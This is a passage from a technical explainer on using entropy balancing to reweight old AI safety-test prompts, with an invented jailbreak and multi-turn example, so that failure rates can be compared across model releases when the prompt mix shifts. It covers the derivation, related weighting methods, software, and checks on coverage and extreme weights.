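### How finely to describe the text

A broad label can hide a change in the mix of prompts. If "jailbreak" covers both a well-known role-play trick and a newer attack that builds up over several messages, the new test set may contain more of the second kind even though the share of jailbreaks is the same. Splitting the label shows the change but leaves fewer old prompts of each kind. Anthropic's 16 policy areas and seven languages make 112 combinations. Adding five attack styles and three length bands would make 1,680, more than the number of prompts in the invented example. Entropy balancing doesn't need a prompt in every combination,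 but where the old set has gaps, the estimate relies on failure rates following the same pattern there as elsewhere, so it becomes important to check coverage.

Hand-made labels are the usual way to describe prompts. Readers can understand them, question them and relate them to a written policy, but they capture only what somebody thought to label. The alternative is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Embeddings pick up differences in topic and wording that nobody anticipated. However, they discard some information, and it's hard to say what an evaluator has matched by balancing, for example, the ninth number in the list.

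An experiment with AI-generated ratings shows that weighting on embeddings can work very badly. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 conversations from PRISM, a public collection. Researchers had steered people toward controversial topics in the source conversations, while people chose their own topics in the target conversations. GPT-5 replaced human raters and scored the replies for helpfulness from 1 to 100, so the team knew the target average. They compressed each exchange's embedding to 15 numbers, added the raters' demographic traits, and used both to estimate weights that also corrected for missing ratings.

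The plain average of the source ratings missed the target by 1.30 points, while the weighted average missed it by 25.49. On a second dataset, with harm ratings on a four-point scale, weighting increased the error from 0.10 to 0.17. On fully synthetic data, weighting reduced the error from 0.73 to 0.48. Combining weights with a model that predicted the ratings worked much better, with an error of 0.46 points on PRISM.

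Some of the 25-point error may come from the weighted-average formula, which divides by the number of ratings instead of the sum of the weights. If the weights averaged 0.7, for example, a mean rating of 80 would become 56. Entropy balancing avoids this error because it constrains the weights to a fixed sum. The experiment is still a good reason to be wary of weighting on detailed text features, especially when few source texts resemble the target.

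Guerdan and colleagues embedded the model's reply along with the user's message, which suited their aim of estimating how people would rate given texts. For a comparison of two models, the embedding should cover only the prompt, because the reply, like later turns, depends on which model is being tested. A sensible compromise is to balance on hand-made labels and use embeddings to sort the prompts into a few groups, adding a group as a covariate if the old model's failure rate clearly differs in that group. Both sets need the same embedding model.

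### Matching published averages

An evaluator who wants to match production traffic doesn't need to see any of it. Chen, Chen and Yu (2022), in *Entropy Balancing for Causal Generalization with Target Sample Summary Information*, study the case in which researchers have full records for the source but only averages for the target. For $n$ old prompts with weights $w_i$ that average 1, the requirement is

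$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, h_k(X_i) = \bar h_k \quad \text{for each } k .$$

Here $X_i$ denotes the covariates of old prompt $i$, and $h_k$ codes one characteristic, for example as 1 for a Spanish prompt and 0 for any other. The evaluator needs only the target averages $\bar h_k$ from the new population, so a developer could share those with an outside evaluator and keep its users' conversations private.

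Different populations can share the same averages, so averages don't generally determine the full distribution of the target, as Chen and colleagues note. In large samples, the weighted estimate is still correct if either the failure rate is a linear function of the matched characteristics or the ratio of target shares to source shares has the same mathematical form as the weights.

Release A fails the linearity test if the evaluator matches only the total shares of jailbreaks and multi-turn prompts. Going from one turn to several adds 3 percentage points to its failure rate on plain prompts and 20 points on jailbreaks, so $m$ could lie anywhere from 4.3% to 7.7%. If nobody publishes the share of prompts that are both jailbreaks and multi-turn, the share after weighting will depend on the pattern in the old set, which may be wrong for the new one.

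Some evidence suggests that averages can be enough. Chen and colleagues describe a study of the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin in which matching on summary figures gave estimates close to those from individual records of the target population. They caution that valid confidence intervals remain an open problem in their setting, because averages alone don't show how much the target population varies. This problem should matter less when the averages come from a very large sample.

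OpenAI publishes suitable figures for part of its traffic. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on October 26, covers ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It breaks them down by topic, by whether the message concerns work, and by whether the user is asking a question, requesting a task or expressing something. Some tables give joint shares, such as the mix of topics within work messages. OpenAI has also published the exact prompts its classifiers use to sort the messages. An evaluator can run the same prompts on an old test set, ideally with the same classifier model, so that the labels mean much the same thing as those in OpenAI's data.

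The published shares contain some error because the first release of the data used a sample of 100,000 messages a month, with random noise added to protect privacy. For a topic with an 8% share, sampling alone gives a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. Within a subgroup of 1,000 messages, the margin would be about 1.7 points. If the old set can't match a noisy figure without extreme weights, it may be better to drop that figure or accept an approximate match.

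The data cover only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and leave out enterprise accounts and Codex use. OpenAI (2026) said in its February report on the project that it also excludes people who give their age as under 18 or who have opted out of letting it train on their data. An evaluator studying teenagers' safety or coding agents would need a different source.

The published figures also show how quickly a target can change. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that requests involving images and other media rose to 7.8% of messages after OpenAI released a new image tool in April. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people over 35 grew by more than 10 percentage points in a year. Usage also varies over shorter periods. Anthropic's June report found that personal use made up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Conversations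 about taxes were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The report also used a new sampling method and a new classifier, so some differences from Anthropic's earlier reports may come from these changes in method.

The main weakness of these statistics for safety work is that they were designed for studying the economy. The columns in OpenAI's data dictionary include topic, country, age group and type of plan, but not harm category, attack technique or number of turns. An outside evaluator could use them to match the subject matter of ordinary conversations, but would have to ask the developer for data on the characteristics most closely tied to failure. In the invented example, three numbers would be enough: the share of jailbreaks, the share of multi-turn prompts, and the share of prompts that are both.

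## Calculating entropy balancing weights

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example knows that 20% of the new prompts are jailbreaks and 50% are multi-turn, but not what share are both. Many different sets of weights would give the old prompts those two shares. Entropy balancing uses the set closest to the starting weights.

In Hainmueller's terms, the old prompts are the control group (which gets the weights), the new prompts are the treated group, and the "treatment" is facing release B instead of release A. The treated group's average outcome is release B's 5.0%. The missing number is $m$, release A's failure rate on the new prompts, which is the outcome the treated group would have had without the treatment. The difference between the two is the average treatment effect on the treated, which most of the software labels ATT.

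### The optimization problem

Number the old prompts from $i = 1$ to $n$, with $n$ = 1,000. Each has a starting weight $q_i$, here 1/1,000, and will receive a final weight $w_i$. As before, $X_i$ denotes the prompt's covariates, $h_k$ codes one characteristic to match, and $\bar h_k$ is the target average of that characteristic. In the example, $h_1$ is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for a plain prompt, $h_2$ is 1 for a multi-turn prompt and 0 for a single-turn one, and the targets are 0.2 and 0.5. Entropy balancing solves

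$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log\frac{w_i}{q_i} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,h_k(X_i) = \bar h_k \ \text{ for each } k, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1, \quad w_i > 0 .$$

These weights sum to 1, whereas those in Chen and colleagues' formula average 1, which changes only the scale. Entropy balancing minimizes the relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when every weight stays at its starting value and grows as the weights move away from those values.

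Three of the possible weightings for the invented example illustrate how one is chosen. In each, jailbreaks make up 20% of the old prompts by weight, and multi-turn prompts make up 50%.

| Weighted share that is both jailbreak and multi-turn | Relative entropy | Release A's weighted failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.448 | 5.15% |
| 10% | 0.416 | 6.00% |
| 15% | 0.448 | 6.85% |

The 10% weighting is the solution because it has the lowest relative entropy of all the weightings that meet the two targets. The calculation doesn't use the recorded failures, so an evaluator can set the weights before seeing how they change the score.

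The starting weights do not have to be equal. If 50 of the old prompts are paraphrases of a single request, the evaluator might start each of them at a fiftieth of the normal weight. Hainmueller also suggests starting with weights from another method and using entropy balancing to remove the remaining imbalance.

Relative entropy is one of several distances that would work here. Hainmueller prefers it because it is less sensitive to errors in the assumptions behind the weights and because it rules out negative weights. *A Framework for Covariate Balance using Bregman Distances* (Josey, Juarez-Colunga and colleagues, 2020) shows that several well-known weighting methods solve the same kind of problem with different distances. The choice of distance can matter a good deal. In the invented example, minimizing the squared distance under the same two constraints would put 19% of the weight on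 multi-turn jailbreaks and give a failure rate of 7.5%. If the target were 15% jailbreaks instead of 20%, that method would give single-turn jailbreaks a negative weight.

### Solving for the weights

The problem has 1,000 unknown weights, but a standard technique reduces it to two unknowns. Attach a multiplier $\theta_k$ to each balance constraint and another, $\mu$, to the constraint that the weights sum to 1. At the solution, the derivative with respect to each weight must be zero:

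$$\log\frac{w_i}{q_i} + 1 - \sum_k \theta_k h_k(X_i) - \mu = 0 .$$

Solving for $w_i$, and choosing $\mu$ so that the weights sum to 1, gives

$$w_i = \frac{q_i \exp\left(\sum_k \theta_k h_k(X_i)\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} q_j \exp\left(\sum_k \theta_k h_k(X_j)\right)} .$$

Each weight is the starting weight multiplied by an exponential function of the prompt's covariates, then rescaled. An exponential is always positive, so the constraint $w_i > 0$ holds automatically. Hainmueller writes the exponent with a minus sign, which reverses the sign of every coefficient but leaves the weights unchanged.

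Only the coefficients $\theta_k$ are still unknown, one for each characteristic. Substituting the formula for the weights back into the original problem gives the dual problem, which has no constraints:

$$\min_{\theta}\ D(\theta) = \log\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \exp\left(\sum_k \theta_k h_k(X_i)\right)\right) - \sum_k \theta_k \bar h_k .$$

The slope of $D$ with respect to $\theta_k$ is the current weighted average of characteristic $k$ minus its target. At the minimum every slope is zero, so every weighted average equals its target. If the constraints are feasible and none is redundant, $D$ has a single minimum, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a merely local one.

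Newton's method finds the minimum quickly. Let $g$ be the list of slopes and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, which is the weighted covariance matrix of the characteristics. Each step updates the coefficients by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - s\,H^{-1} g .$$

The step length $s$ is normally 1, but Hainmueller's algorithm searches for a better length when a full step would overshoot.

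### The example by hand

In the old set, 20% of jailbreaks and 20% of plain prompts are multi-turn. Because the two characteristics are unrelated, the sum inside $D$ splits into two factors. Write $a$ for the jailbreak coefficient and $b$ for the multi-turn coefficient. Then

$$D(a,b) = \log(0.5 + 0.5e^{a}) - 0.2a + \log(0.8 + 0.2e^{b}) - 0.5b .$$

Setting the two slopes to zero gives

$$\frac{0.5e^{a}}{0.5+0.5e^{a}} = 0.2 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.2e^{b}}{0.8+0.2e^{b}} = 0.5 ,$$

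so $e^a = 0.25$ and $e^b = 4$. The coefficients are the logarithms of these, about −1.386 and +1.386. Being a jailbreak multiplies a prompt's weight by 0.25, and being multi-turn multiplies it by 4. A multi-turn jailbreak gets both factors, which cancel out.

| Prompt type (invented data) | Old share | Multiplier | Weighted share | Release A's failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
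| Plain, single-turn | 40% | 1 | 40% | 1% | 0.4 points |
| Plain, multi-turn | 10% | 4 | 40% | 4% | 1.6 points |
| Jailbreak, single-turn | 40% | 0.25 | 10% | 10% | 1.0 point |
| Jailbreak, multi-turn | 10% | 1 | 10% | 30% | 3.0 points |
| All | 100% | | 100% | | 6.0% |

Weighting lowers Release A's failure rate from 7.8% to 6.0%, and the 6.0% is the estimate of $m$. Of the 2.8-point drop between the two headline scores, 1.8 points come from the change in prompts and 1.0 point from the change of model. That 1.0 point could still be due to chance, since weighting usually makes an estimate less precise.

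With more covariates, the sum rarely splits this way, and a computer has to take the Newton steps. In this example, the steps start from $a = b = 0$. The slopes are 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for jailbreaks and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 for multi-turn prompts, and the variances are 0.25 and 0.16. The first step sets $a$ to −0.3/0.25 = −1.2 and $b$ to 0.3/0.16 = 1.875.

| Newton steps taken | $a$ | $b$ | Jailbreaks | Multi-turn | Release A's weighted failure rate |
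|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 20.0% | 7.80% |
| 1 | −1.200 | 1.875 | 23.1% | 62.0% | 7.38% |
| 2 | −1.377 | 1.367 | 20.2% | 49.5% | 5.99% |
| 3 | −1.386 | 1.386 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 6.00% |

### When the weighted failure rate is right

*Entropy Balancing is Doubly Robust* (Zhao and Percival, 2017) gives conditions, missing from Hainmueller's paper, under which the weighted average approaches the true value as the samples grow. An estimator is doubly robust if it relies on two models and gives the right answer in large samples when at least one of them is correct. Zhao and Percival show that entropy balancing has this property even though it doesn't explicitly fit either model.

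One of the two models describes failure. Suppose release A's failure rate is linear in the balanced characteristics, so that a prompt with covariates $x$ fails with probability $\beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k h_k(x)$. The weighted failure rate of the old prompts is then, on average,

$$\sum_i w_i\left(\beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k h_k(X_i)\right) = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k \bar h_k .$$

The right-hand side is release A's failure rate on the new prompts. Any weights that sum to 1 and match the averages would give the same result, whichever distance we minimize to choose them.

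The other model describes how the two sets differ. Let $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ be the shares of new and old prompts with covariates $x$ (or the densities, if a covariate such as length is continuous). The condition is

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)} = \alpha + \sum_k \theta_k h_k(x) .$$

If this holds, the true ratio has the same exponential form as the weights. In large samples, the estimated coefficients approach the true ones, and the joint distribution of the covariates in the weighted old set approaches that in the new set, including combinations of covariates that the balance constraints leave out.

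Release A does not meet the linearity condition, because extra turns raise its failure rate much more on jailbreaks than on plain prompts. The 6.0% estimate therefore depends on the ratio condition. In the old set, jailbreaks and plain prompts are equally likely to be multi-turn, and this stays true after the weights are multiplied by one factor for jailbreaks and another for multi-turn prompts. The estimate is right if it is also true of the new set, which would mean that 100 of the new set's 1,000 prompts are multi-turn jailbreaks. If release A had instead failed on 13% of multi-turn jailbreaks, its failure rate would have been linear, and the answer would have been 4.3% however many multi-turn jailbreaks the new set contained.

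A failure rate can't be exactly linear in something like prompt length, because a straight line eventually goes below 0% or above 100%. With a few yes-or-no covariates, the evaluator can avoid this problem by also matching the share of prompts with each combination of values. Both models then hold automatically, and entropy balancing amounts to reweighting each combination separately.

Both versions of the result still require overlap and no unmeasured differences. If the new jailbreaks use a technique that release A handles badly and no covariate records that technique, the estimate will be too low, even if all the measured covariates are perfectly balanced.

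Zhao and Percival also prove that the estimate always lies within the range of the observed outcomes, so a weighted failure rate can't be negative. They show that if failure is linear for both releases and the ratio condition holds, no estimator in a broad class is more precise in large samples.

### Raking, logistic weights and energy balancing

Survey researchers have solved a similar problem for decades by raking. They scale the weights to match one characteristic, then the next, and repeat until all of them match. In the invented example, matching the jailbreak share multiplies the weights of jailbreaks by 0.4 and plain prompts by 1.6. Matching the multi-turn share then multiplies the weights of multi-turn prompts by 2.5 and single-turn prompts by 0.625. The combined multipliers are 1 for multi-turn jailbreaks, 4 for multi-turn plain prompts, 0.25 for single-turn jailbreaks and 1 for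 single-turn plain prompts, the same as the entropy balancing weights.

Entropy balancing is closely related to raking. Hainmueller cites work from 1968 showing how to fit a table of shares to known totals by minimizing relative entropy, and *Optimization Perspective on Raking* (2024) also treats raking as an optimization problem. Either method works when all the targets are shares of categories. Entropy balancing can also match the mean or variance of continuous covariates, such as prompt length.

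A more common approach in medicine and economics is to pool the old and new prompts and fit a logistic regression that predicts which set each prompt belongs to. If $e(x)$ is the predicted probability that a prompt with covariates $x$ is new, each old prompt gets a weight proportional to $e(x)/(1-e(x))$. When the two sets are the same size, $e(x)/(1-e(x))$ estimates the ratio $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$. Zhao and Percival show that entropy balancing fits the same logistic model with a different loss function. The usual loss function is minimized when the observed set labels are as probable as possible, while the entropy balancing one is minimized when the weighted covariate averages of the old prompts match the averages of the new prompts.

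The two approaches agree when the logistic model is correct, but not otherwise. Suppose 150 of the 200 new jailbreaks are multi-turn, and the evaluator fits a logistic model with one term for jailbreaks and one for multi-turn prompts. The model multiplies a prompt's weight by 0.2 if it is a jailbreak and by 5 if it is multi-turn. After weighting, 16.7% of the old prompts are jailbreaks and 55.6% are multi-turn, so neither share matches its target. Release A's weighted failure rate is 5.7%. Entropy balancing gives 6.0%, and the correct value is 6.85%. To fix these errors, the evaluator could add a term for multi-turn jailbreaks to the logistic model, or also match the share of multi-turn jailbreaks when using entropy balancing.

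In practice, people who use logistic weights check the balance, adjust the model and check again. Entropy balancing makes these repeated checks unnecessary for the characteristics it is told to balance. It also needs only the averages of those characteristics across the new prompts, whereas an ordinary logistic regression needs their values for every new prompt.

Simulations tend to favor entropy balancing. Zhao and Percival created 1,000 artificial datasets for each of several conditions and compared entropy balancing with logistic weights and with covariate balancing propensity scores, which build balance into the logistic fit. Entropy balancing gave the least variable estimates when the logistic model was correct but the outcome model was not. In a second set of simulations, its estimates were also more precise when it balanced covariates that affected only the outcome. An evaluator should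 therefore consider matching a characteristic that strongly predicts failure even if its share has hardly changed. According to Jann (2021), the simplest version of the covariate balancing propensity score method, which has exactly as many balance conditions as coefficients, gives the same weights as entropy balancing.

All these methods depend on someone choosing what to match. Huling and Mak (2022), in *Energy Balancing of Covariate Distributions*, propose a method that tries to match the whole distribution at once. Let $Z$ and $Z'$ be the covariates of two prompts drawn at random from the weighted old set, and $V$ and $V'$ those of two prompts from the new set. The energy distance is

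$$2\,E\lVert Z - V\rVert - E\lVert Z - Z'\rVert - E\lVert V - V'\rVert ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is ordinary straight-line distance and $E$ denotes an average over random draws. It compares how far apart prompts from different sets are with how far apart prompts from the same set are, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Energy balancing chooses the weights that make it as small as possible.

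In the invented example, the old set contains every type of prompt, so the weights could bring the distance to zero. With 150 multi-turn jailbreaks in the new set, the method would give the correct 6.85% even if no one had thought to match that combination. But it needs the covariates of individual new prompts, because the distances between prompts can't be calculated from averages.

Energy balancing also treats all covariates as equally important. Huling and Mak put them on a common scale before measuring distance, so a difference in punctuation counts as much as one in attack technique. They acknowledge that matching chosen averages may work better when only the averages differ. They suggest using the energy distance to compare weights from different methods, which an evaluator could do even after choosing entropy balancing.

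The Times/Siena Poll, an American political poll, is switching to energy balancing, according to the blog series *Survey Statistics* (2026). The post raises an unanswered question about how the method treats groups that the sample missed entirely. In safety tests, these groups would be types of prompt missing from the old set. The method presumably gives more weight to the most similar prompts available, which may not be similar enough.

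Entropy balancing seems a better default than energy balancing for most comparisons of two releases, because evaluators usually know something about which prompts cause failures, and outsiders often have only averages. If the new prompts are available individually and there are few covariates, evaluators can also run energy balancing as an easy check on whether the chosen averages missed an important combination of covariates.

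### Carrying an experiment to a new population

Medical researchers use entropy balancing for a closely related purpose, which is to estimate how a trial's comparison of two treatments would turn out in a different population. *Transporting Experimental Results with Entropy Balancing* (Josey, Berkowitz et al., 2020) weights the trial's participants so that their average characteristics match the target population's, then compares the treatments in the weighted data. The paper applies the method to a trial of blood pressure treatment in people with diabetes, with a survey sample of US adults with diabetes as the target.

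A developer who ran both releases on the old prompts can likewise carry over the gap between their scores instead of release A's score alone. Josey and colleagues show that, if the ratio condition holds, only this gap has to be the same in both populations among cases with the same covariates. A hidden feature of the new prompts that lowers both releases' scores by the same number of points would then not bias the estimated gap.

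Josey and colleagues prefer a version of entropy balancing that weights each treatment group separately, so that both groups match the target and therefore each other. In their simulations, it was usually much more precise than weighting the whole trial at once. Each patient in a trial receives only one treatment, so the two groups contain different people and always differ a little by chance. Two models, however, can answer exactly the same prompts, so they can share one set of weights, and weighting their results separately or together gives the same answer.

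In the simulations with 1,000 people in each sample and an outcome model of the wrong form, regression alone underestimated a true effect of 8.9 by 1.41 on average, while entropy balancing was off by only 0.08. But when a covariate that changed the treatment effect was left out, every method was biased by about 0.2, so a true effect of −0.1 gave an average estimate of about +0.1. With 200 trial participants, 500 people in the target sample and little overlap between them, the preferred version of entropy balancing found a solution in only 49.0% of runs.

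### Adding an outcome model

An evaluator who has the old results prompt by prompt can also fit an outcome model. Call its predicted failure rate for a prompt $\hat g(x)$, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if release A failed on old prompt $i$ and 0 if it did not. With $n'$ new prompts, the doubly robust estimate is

$$\hat m = \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{new}} \hat g(X_j) \;+\; \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{old}} w_i\left(Y_i - \hat g(X_i)\right) .$$

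The left-hand sum predicts release A's failure rate on the new prompts. The right-hand sum corrects that prediction using the outcome model's errors on the old prompts, weighted to resemble the new ones. If the outcome model is right, its errors average to zero and the correction adds no bias. If it is wrong but the weights are right, the correction removes the prediction's bias.

Zhao and Percival point out that adding an outcome model doesn't change the weighted estimate if the model is linear and uses only the balanced characteristics. A linear regression on the invented data, with one term for jailbreaks and one for multi-turn prompts, predicts a failure rate of 7.5% on the new mix. The weighted errors average −1.5 points, and adding them to the prediction gives 6.0%, the same as the estimate from weighting alone. The two agree because the weights already match every characteristic the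 regression uses.

The outcome model helps when it includes something that the weights leave out. Adding a term for multi-turn jailbreaks makes the predictions 1%, 4%, 10% and 30% for the four types, and the weighted errors are then zero. If 150 of the new prompts are multi-turn jailbreaks, the estimate is 6.85%. To calculate this estimate, the evaluator needs to know how many of the new prompts are both multi-turn and jailbreaks.

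Matching that combination directly would have given the same answer here. An outcome model is more useful when there are many combinations, because it can include terms that would make the weights extreme if the evaluator tried to match them all. The model still needs to be fairly simple, because release A's 78 failures can't support dozens of terms.

Combining weighting with an outcome regression doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate if both the weighting and outcome models are wrong. In one of Zhao and Percival's simulations where neither model was correct, combining logistic weights with an outcome regression did worse than using the logistic weights alone. In Guerdan and colleagues' experiment with AI-generated ratings, the combination did much better than weighting alone. It makes sense to report both estimates and look into any large gap between them.

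### Pseudocode and software

The pseudocode below shows the whole calculation. `X` has one row for each old prompt and one column for each characteristic, and `X'` is its transpose.

```
inputs: X       characteristics of the old prompts
        q       starting weights, summing to 1
        target  average of each characteristic in the new set
        y       1 if the old model failed on the prompt, else 0

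theta = 0 for every characteristic
repeat up to 200 times:
    w   = q * exp(X theta)
    w   = w / sum(w)
    gap = X'w - target
    if every gap is below 0.000001 in size:
        return w and sum(w * y)
    H    = X' diag(w) X - (X'w)(X'w)'
    step = solve(H, gap)
    halve step until D(theta - step) is lower than D(theta)
    theta = theta - step
report failure: targets out of reach or characteristics redundant
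```

Existing packages handle awkward cases better than a few lines of home-made code. In R, the `ebal` package implements Hainmueller's algorithm. Its tutorial, *Entropy Balancing*, tests the method on a well-known job-training study. An experiment had estimated that the training raised earnings by $1,794. Comparing trainees with a very different group from a national survey gave an estimate of −$635, and weighting that group changed it to +$1,273. The tutorial advises starting by balancing simple averages and adding others as needed, since too many can make the problem unsolvable. It also recommends taking logarithms of highly skewed covariates, which would probably include prompt length.

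*WeightIt* (Greifer, 2026) is an R package that offers many weighting methods through one command, which makes the methods easy to compare. Version 1.7.0 was current in April 2026. If the variable `new` is 1 for new prompts and 0 for old ones, the call for the invented example is `weightit(new ~ jailbreak + multi_turn, data = prompts, method = "ebal", estimand = "ATT")`. The package's manual page, *Entropy Balancing*, also describes an option to match quantiles, such as the median prompt length. Users of the statistics program Stata can choose between Jann's `ebalfit` and Hainmueller and Xu's `ebalance`.

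Yang's *Entropy Balancing for Binary and Continuous Treatment* provides a Python package, also called `ebal`, which reached version 1.0.0 in December 2025. Meta's *Balance v0.20.0* (2026) includes raking, which gives the same weights as entropy balancing when all the targets are category shares, but it doesn't list entropy balancing itself among its main methods.

The US Census Bureau uses entropy balancing in its surveys, for example to correct for nonresponse to the American Community Survey during the pandemic. Its Python package, *entropy-balance-weighting*, suits an outside evaluator because it takes the target averages directly, so the evaluator doesn't need the new prompts. The package can also limit how far any weight moves. If that limit makes the targets unreachable, it returns a close match and shows which averages it missed. However, it doesn't automatically keep the total weight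 fixed. In the documentation's example, five starting weights of 1 become weights that sum to 4.9. To prevent this, the evaluator should add a column of ones to the characteristics and set its target to 1.

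## Checking coverage, balance and precision

When an entropy balancing program finishes normally, the weighted averages match their targets. But 6.0% may still be a poor estimate of $m$ if the old set lacks a kind of prompt that matters, the new mix differs in a way the targets leave out, or a few prompts receive most of the total weight.

### Whether the old prompts can reach the target

If none of release A's 1,000 prompts let the model use tools, the weighted share of prompts with tools is zero whatever the weights, so no weights can match a new population in which that share is 30%. Zhao and Percival give the general condition. Each old prompt can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its characteristics. Positive weights can match the target averages only if those averages lie inside the convex hull, which is the smallest convex shape that encloses all the points.

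Two targets can be impossible to meet together even if each is within range on its own. Suppose the old set had no multi-turn jailbreaks. No prompt would then count toward both the jailbreak share and the multi-turn share, so the two shares could not add up to more than 100%, and a target of 60% for each would be impossible. Logistic regression might not reveal the problem because, as Zhao and Percival point out, it can have a solution when entropy balancing has none. The evaluator would then get weights that miss the targets.

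Entropy balancing can also run successfully when coverage is inadequate. If the old set had no multi-turn jailbreaks, the weights could still match the original targets of 20% jailbreaks and 50% multi-turn prompts exactly, by putting 20% on single-turn jailbreaks, 50% on plain multi-turn prompts and 30% on plain single-turn prompts. Release A's estimated failure rate would then be 4.3%, which would make it look safer than release B. The estimate is low because it leaves out multi-turn jailbreaks, on which release A fails 30% of the time.

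The simplest safeguard is to count the old and new prompts in each combination of the most important characteristics and look for combinations with few or no old prompts. An outsider who has only averages for the new population can still count the old prompts in each combination.

Hainmueller describes three situations in which entropy balancing runs into trouble:

- The targets contradict each other. An evaluator might ask for language shares that add up to 103%, for example. Published shares that contain rounding or random noise can cause a small version of this problem, which goes away if the evaluator leaves out one category.
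- The targets are consistent, but no positive weights can reach them, as with the missing tool prompts.
- Weights exist, but some are extreme. If two of the 1,000 old prompts had tools and the target were 30%, each would get 15% of the total weight. A single failure on either would add 15 percentage points to release A's failure rate.

The effective sample size measures how much information survives the weighting. It is the number of equally weighted prompts that would give roughly the same precision:

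$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} .$$

With the two heavily weighted tool prompts, it would be about 22. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that displays this number on its dashboards beside each day's estimate of how often users see content that breaks the rules.

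Collapses this severe happen in AI evaluation. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) weights stored answers to estimate how well a model would do if it wrote $N$ answers and returned the one a scoring model rated highest. The test set held 3,973 school mathematics problems, but the weighted data gave only about as much precision as 25 unweighted problems with 256 answers per problem, and about 10 with 512. The main results only go up to 256 answers per problem.

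### What each remedy changes

An evaluator who can't match the targets, or can match them only with extreme weights, has several options, all of which change what the estimate measures. The table applies some of them to the invented example, where the exact solution is available for comparison.

| Method (invented data) | Jailbreaks | Multi-turn | Effective sample size | Release A's weighted failure rate |
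|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match both shares exactly | 20% | 50% | 471 | 6.00% |
| Drop the multi-turn target | 20% | 20% | 735 | 4.08% |
| Allow each share to miss by 5 points | 25% | 45% | 575 | 6.51% |
| Cut weights to twice the average, then rescale | 25% | 37.5% | 692 | 6.50% |
| Limit weights to 3.5 times the average while matching | 20% | 50% | 510 | 6.85% |

Dropping a target is the crudest remedy. The estimate then applies to a population with the new share of jailbreaks but the old share of multi-turn prompts. In this example, dropping the target reverses the conclusion, because release B's 5.0% is worse than 4.08%.

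Approximate balance keeps every characteristic but lets the averages miss their targets by a small amount. Chen and colleagues suggest it for cases where exact balance is impossible, and note that it can allow more characteristics to be included. *A Python Library For Empirical Calibration* (2019) has an option for relaxing the targets. However, *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) warns that the remaining imbalance often biases the estimate, even though the variance is lower. In the example, a five-point tolerance moves the estimate by half a point, which is half the adjusted difference between the releases.

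Trimming reduces the largest weights. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison* (2022), a paper on comparing medical trials, tests a common version that replaces every weight above the 95th percentile with the value at that percentile. That rule would change nothing in the invented example, because a tenth of the prompts share the largest weight. Capping weights at twice the average would lower the largest ones, but the shares would no longer match.

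Hainmueller's version of trimming is meant to preserve the match by using the trimmed weights as starting weights and solving again. The Python library instead includes the limit in the optimization. In the example, a limit of 3.5 times the average reduces the weight on plain multi-turn prompts, so multi-turn jailbreaks must receive more. Their share rises from 10% to 15%, and the estimate also rises. A limit below 2.5 times the average would make the targets unreachable, because the 200 multi-turn prompts must receive half the total weight.

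The last option is to narrow the target. If the old set has no prompts with tools, the evaluator can remove those prompts from release B's results and compare the releases on the rest. The comparison then covers only part of the deployment, and the report should state how large that part is. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights* describes an alternative that keeps exact balance while changing the target population as little as possible. For a kind of prompt that is missing altogether, narrowing seems the best choice because readers can see exactly what the comparison leaves out.

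### What WildChat shows about old prompts

The WildChat experiments give some idea of how accurate estimates are when evaluators use old prompts without weights. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that failure rates on these conversations from 2023 and 2024 differed from the real rates in ChatGPT by a factor of 2.44 on average. The factor was 1.75 for deployment simulation, which used recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat results also correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

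Prompts two or three years old gave rough but usable estimates for ordinary chat. Better weights could probably remove only part of the 2.44-fold error, because forecasts from recent conversations also had errors, many of them caused by the test environment.

Sheahan and Carroll found raw errors about 37 times as large in the six agentic categories as elsewhere, a difference the average hides. A few very large errors probably account for that figure. If all six categories had been wrong by a factor of 37, the plain average across the eight misalignment categories would have been at least 28-fold, but they report 3.6-fold.

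About 67% of the sampled conversations had two user turns or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. An evaluator could have given the longer conversations more weight, but the sample would still have lacked long tasks with tools.

The blog post by Sheahan and Carroll and the paper by Williams and colleagues give different figures for what looks like the same experiment. For the misalignment categories, the average error is 3.6-fold in the post and 2.5-fold in the paper when the judge can read the model's reasoning, and 4.0-fold in the post and 3.1-fold in the paper when it can't. Sheahan and Carroll explain that they included more models, adding o3 and GPT-5 to the paper's three.

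### Characteristics that the weights leave out

Entropy balancing matches only the averages on its list, so the next check is to compare other averages. In a variant of the invented example, 20% of the new prompts are jailbreaks and 50% are multi-turn, as before, but 18% are both. Release A's true failure rate on this mix is

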